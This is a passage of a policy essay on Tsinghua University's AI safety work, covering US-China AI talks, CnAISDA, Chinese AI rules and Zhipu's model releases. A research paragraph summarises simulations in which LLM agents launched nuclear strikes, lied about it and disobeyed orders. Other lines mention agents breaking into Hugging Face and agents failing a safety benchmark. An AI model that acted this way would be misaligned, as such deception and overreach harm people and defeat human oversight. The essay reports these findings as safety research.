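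However, the United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. The 2024 agreement was new because China joined the commitment. The talks may have helped Chinese officials see that such a statement was acceptable, but neither think tank has produced evidence of this. The organisers apparently did not expect the agreement, since Xiao and Zhu had written that April that the American election made the two governments unlikely to talk specifically about military AI.

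Official contacts on AI resumed under Donald Trump. The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to launch a dialogue, and officials held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the governments announced the incident channel and another round of talks for November at the end of it, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Wu (2026) judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, and called the Chinese statement light on details.

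The incident channel closely resembles what Qi and Xiao had asked for a few months earlier. But hotlines are an old idea, and officials had new reasons to want one after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The September session was also part of trade talks, whereas the dialogue between CISS and Brookings had focused on military questions.

The leaders' choice of words suggests that the glossaries had little effect. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The American glossary has an entry for "artificial intelligence" but none for "super intelligence".

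Qi writes that unofficial dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, provides a slightly better clue. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* draws on conversations with a core participant in the unofficial talks and someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. They expected the November round to cover shared grades of risk and rules for reporting incidents, including how quickly a government must report and what happens if it does not. They also wanted more countries to take part. So the unofficial participants were at least helping to explain the official agenda to the public, but this does not show whether they helped to write it.

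Little had been settled by late November. In a speech that Sputnik's Chinese service reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the new round had begun and that the two governments were setting up the warning channel. Nearly a week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

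Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go much further than the nuclear agreement of 2024. Xi himself said more generally that AI should always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). The governments could both accept such a statement and still disagree about which weapons it rules out, as the two definitions of autonomous weapons show.

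On 24 November, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the official round as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place, so it is not yet evidence for or against the unofficial talks.

### Talks that bind nobody

David Edelman, like Hass a former US official, defends the dialogue in his conversation with Hass but does not claim that it has much influence. He says that the two countries do not trust each other, and that the talks rest on a shared interest in avoiding a war neither side intended. In his view, outsiders can explore ideas that governments remain free to disown, and can spend a hundred hours on a subject, which officials rarely can. He accepts that unofficial talks never have more access than official ones, and only hopes that they contribute better ideas. Xiao goes further and treats mistrust as a reason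 to talk.

These are sensible arguments, though all three people help to run the dialogue and have reason to think well of it. Hass also says that several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. He may be right, but this makes the dialogue very hard to judge, because a failing dialogue would also produce a run of fruitless meetings.

Participants in the dialogue cannot commit their governments to anything, but how much this matters depends on the subject. Both governments gain if each understands the other's vocabulary and knows whom to call in an emergency, so they have reason to use a shared glossary or an emergency contact without being forced to. A promise to hold back a dangerous model or weapon would need checks, because a government might gain an advantage by secretly breaking it. Unofficial experts can help design those checks, but only governments can let inspectors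 in. The dialogue is therefore better suited to preventing misunderstandings than to enforcing the red lines that IDAIS has called for.

### Military research at Tsinghua

Some critics object to Tsinghua itself as a partner. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, civilian and military bodies share technology and research. In 2018 You Zheng, then a vice president of Tsinghua, wrote that the university would tie its AI work closely to this policy. He also wrote that the science and technology commission of China's top military body had entrusted Tsinghua with building a military AI laboratory. The following year the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rated Tsinghua "very high risk" in its tracker of Chinese universities' defence links.

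The US government has since acted against two organisations close to the university. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List, so American firms need a licence to export to it. The department said Zhipu's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute with many ties to Tsinghua scholars, for developing large models and chips for defence purposes. BAAI had co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Beijing a year earlier. Neither entry covers Tsinghua, but they make it harder to treat Beijing's safety community as separate from those Washington regards as a military threat.

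These ties are partly an advantage in talks about military AI, because a university with no connection to the Chinese armed forces would be a poor channel for learning how they think or sending them a message. American universities do defence research too, and MIT runs a laboratory for the Pentagon.

The dialogue also seems to reveal little of military value. The American glossary draws on published government documents where possible, and Kahl's proposal for exchanging methods of testing military AI covers principles and paperwork but excludes code. Joint technical research would be riskier, since a method for finding dangerous abilities in a model may also help someone develop them.

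In her reply to Sisson, Xiao writes that China regards the Entity List and American export controls as attempts to contain its AI development, and that the resulting mistrust leaves little room for cooperation. She accepts that some subjects are too sensitive to share, but suggests that each government define them clearly and not keep adding to them, so that experts can exchange safety principles and good practice on everything else.

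## How far Tsinghua's safety work affects AI policy and AI companies in China

The hopeful view is that a few well-placed Tsinghua professors are moving China's leadership towards action on severe risks. MIRI leans towards this view. It lists warnings by Yao, Xue and Xiao alongside a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Singer and colleagues partly agree, and call the creation of CnAISDA a "significant victory" for people who had long warned of catastrophe.

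Sceptics think CnAISDA represents China at foreign meetings but doesn't restrain anyone in China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* supports this view, saying that many academic debates on AI "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking".

### CnAISDA's origins and its address

China wanted an AI safety institute partly so that it could join an international network of such institutes, whose first meeting the United States was preparing in 2024. According to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. Officials settled on a domestic network, which spared them from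 choosing among the competitors. By then the international network had already met in San Francisco without China as a member.

CnAISDA launched in Paris on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) already described the association's website on 6 February. Its eight founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and CCID. CCID mostly promotes industrial development, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to balance the members who worry about safety.

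The association named no director at its launch. I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) records that Yao's Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's I-AIIG organised the event, Xue chaired it and Yao spoke. The association's address is probably at Tsinghua because people there did much of the practical work, so it is weak evidence of who has authority over the association. Sheehan heard that CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, although it is not formally part of the government.

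At the launch, CnAISDA presented a six-point initiative. It called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI and for safety institutes around the world to compare risks and methods. It also called for joint action against terrorist uses of AI, help for developing countries, scientific agreement on red lines, and the means to stop dangerous models from spreading.

The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text makes a weaker request for early warnings without thresholds. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. All six points are about international cooperation, and none gives CnAISDA the job of checking Chinese models.

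### How it compares with Britain's institute

Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack, and study how developers could make safety cases. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own. Its website was only in English, which is odd for a body meant to influence Chinese developers. The same researchers repeated these criticisms later that year in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

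The British institute had its own engineers to use the access companies gave it, while CnAISDA had to borrow engineers from its members. Legal power was not the main difference, because the British institute also relied on companies to give it access voluntarily.

By July 2026 the association was at least active. Its closed-door workshop in Shanghai drew more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. The speakers I-AIIG names all came from member institutions. I-AIIG describes the association as a platform for dialogue that represents China abroad, and its account gives no sign of a separate staff or budget.

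CnAISDA still lacks a domestic mandate. Writing after the presidents' May 2026 summit, Sheehan could not tell whether it had any power beyond that of its members. That same month, the government gave AI security testing work to another body. China's national cyber emergency response team, CNCERT, announced a testing programme under the guidance of several government agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026).

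Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the infrastructure for testing models, while Tsinghua and other Beijing institutions work out which risks to test for and promote international standards. This is a fair defence of the network's design, but Triolo also sees little evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. If no institution in the network has that power, a developer can decline to take part.

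### Who writes China's AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has written and enforced most of the country's binding AI rules. It runs a compulsory system for registering and testing models before release, which has mostly served to control political content. In May 2026 it issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which require developers to get better at blocking and reversing improper actions, The Straits Times reported. Tsinghua's professors have no regulatory authority, so they have to persuade the officials who write and enforce the rules.

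The best-documented case of a Tsinghua scholar shaping policy is that of Xue, who chaired the committee that drew up the 2021 ethical norms. The committee had published governance principles in 2019. Neither document was binding, but Sheehan finds that some of the principles from the science ministry's committees have influenced the language of later policy, including China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

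This channel has become less useful because the science ministry has been less involved in domestic regulation since a reorganisation in 2023. The science ministry led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, but the industry ministry took the lead when the government turned these into a regulation in 2025.

Tsinghua's involvement in the Beijing AI Principles is also documented, but only at the institutional level. BAAI issued the principles in May 2019 together with Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry group. They encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and warn against a "malicious AI race". The principles were early in raising these concerns, but they were voluntary. The scholar most closely associated with them is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

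There is much less evidence that Tsinghua's safety work influences the Party's top leadership. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first dedicated meeting on AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi repeated nearly the same list in his July 2026 speech.

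Any Tsinghua influence on the session is an inference. CnAISDA had asked for early warnings two months before the Politburo used this language, but early warning and emergency response are stock terms in Chinese disaster policy, and the professor who lectured the Politburo that day, Zheng Nanning, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University.

The same is true of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 revises every year under the CAC's guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, and that humans might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. Its appendices set out how to grade risks and manage agents. The framework is not compulsory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering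 AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

One of the principles in TC260's document is "risk-oriented and agile governance". Xue's committee included agile governance in its 2019 principles, so he may have helped bring the term into Chinese policy. But the World Economic Forum was already promoting it in 2018, and the document's preface credits research institutes and companies without naming them. The expert publicly associated with the previous version was Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. China Daily reported that he wrote a commentary for the CAC's website on guarding humanity's long-term survival.

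Official interest in extreme risks has grown, whether or not Tsinghua's work is the reason. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that groups within China had raised these issues and won some interest from the leadership, which was still undecided. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank was probably CAICT, which published a safety report in November 2025 (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* links to a translation). If so, a founding member of CnAISDA does not share Yao's and Xue's sense of urgency.

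### What Tsinghua's researchers test

Much of Tsinghua's technical safety research is on how models fail. Huang Minlie's Conversational AI (CoAI) group built *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2024), one of the larger safety tests for agents. Its 2,000 test cases are set in 349 simulated environments, such as an email account or a bank, and cover eight kinds of harm, including leaked data, lost property and physical injury.

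In each case the agent receives an instruction and a set of tools, and the researchers record what it does. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, while others are innocent but will lead an agent to do damage if it acts without checking. The researchers trained a second language model on examples labelled by people to judge from this record whether the agent behaved safely. The agent's score is the percentage of cases it handled safely.

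None of the 16 agents in the study scored above 60 percent. Zhang, Cui and colleagues identified two basic weaknesses. Agents used tools unreliably, for example by filling in details the user had never given, and they often failed to notice that an action was risky. Adding safety instructions to the prompt was not enough to fix these weaknesses. The agents ran on models from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The scores also depend on a judging model, and its mistakes affect them.

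Research by Xu Wei's team at Yao's institute, IIIS, is closer to Yao's own fears. In *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 language models acted as autonomous agents under pressure to complete a mission. Without being told to, some agents took catastrophic actions, such as launching a nuclear strike, and then deceived others about what they had done. Some disobeyed direct orders. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. The simulations cannot show how often this would happen in a real command system, but they do show that a model trained to be harmless may still cause harm when its task conflicts with that training. Xu presented the institute's more recent work on safety benchmarks at CnAISDA's 2026 workshop.

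Zhu Jun's group studies robustness, meaning whether a model still works when someone tampers with its input. A carefully chosen pattern that looks meaningless to a person can make an image-recognition system mistake one face for another. The group develops such attacks and defences against them. RealAI, a company that grew out of this research in 2018, sells tools for finding these weaknesses.

Tsinghua researchers also work directly with companies. When the open-source agent OpenClaw became a national security concern in 2026, researchers from Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group published a framework for protecting it at five stages of its operation, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Such research is most useful to developers that want a safer product, but Alvin Graylin, who attended the 2026 Shanghai conference, found that Chinese frontier laboratories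 generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules.

### Zhipu's promises

Zhipu (Z.ai) is the best test of whether Tsinghua's safety work reaches a frontier developer, because Tsinghua researchers founded the company in 2019. In 2022 Tang Jie's group at Tsinghua trained GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model with 130 billion parameters, and released its weights. Zhipu paid for the computing. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, at a valuation of about $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

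Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when developers announced them in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit the following February, stating what level of risk they would find intolerable and how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

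Tang spoke at CnAISDA's launch during the Paris summit and called for safety strategies at the level of the model, the individual and the nation. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed domestic commitments in December 2024 that closely followed the Seoul text. CnAISDA hosted a slightly stronger version in July 2025, but DeepSeek, which had signed the December version, was not among the signatories.

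Zhipu did more in August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5 percent, slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5, on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce known software flaws. Zhipu held back the weights at first, limited the most sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners, and published a list of 2,436 flaws the model had found in other people's software. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

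Tsinghua researchers took part in the trials of GLM-5.3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But the trials it describes measured how well the model could find flaws, not whether its safeguards would stop a criminal. The staged release also dealt with only one model and one kind of danger, whereas under the Seoul framework Zhipu was meant to tell outsiders in advance when it would stop. It is unclear whether Zhipu had published such a framework by late 2026.

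Other Chinese companies were becoming more careful at about the same time. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance and on limits on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. The most likely common cause is that the models had become good at hacking, which would worry a company whether or not Tsinghua had influenced it.

### Whether Tsinghua speeds up what it warns about

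Tsinghua professors and graduates also founded Moonshot, Baichuan, ModelBest and the video-generation company ShengShu. A critic can fairly say the university has done more to advance powerful AI than to restrain it. Zhipu's models are the clearest example. After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, security researchers worried that it made advanced hacking much cheaper, because it rivalled leading American models at roughly half the running cost (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)).

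*Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tang argued in July 2026, much as Fu had, that openness makes AI more secure. But openness helps only if defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu has acknowledged it cannot control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. Holding the weights back gives defenders time to repair flaws first, but attackers will eventually get the model.

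A better reply is that people who build powerful models learn how to test them. Triolo says researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have the engineering skill to examine a model from the inside because they train large models themselves. Officials may also take a warning more seriously from someone who helped build the industry. These are good reasons for a university to train models, but they don't justify its spin-offs releasing dangerous ones.

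The objection applies more to the university as a whole than to Yao or Xue, who did not build GLM. The technology would also probably have spread almost as fast without Zhipu, because DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not grow out of Tsinghua, have released strong open models too.
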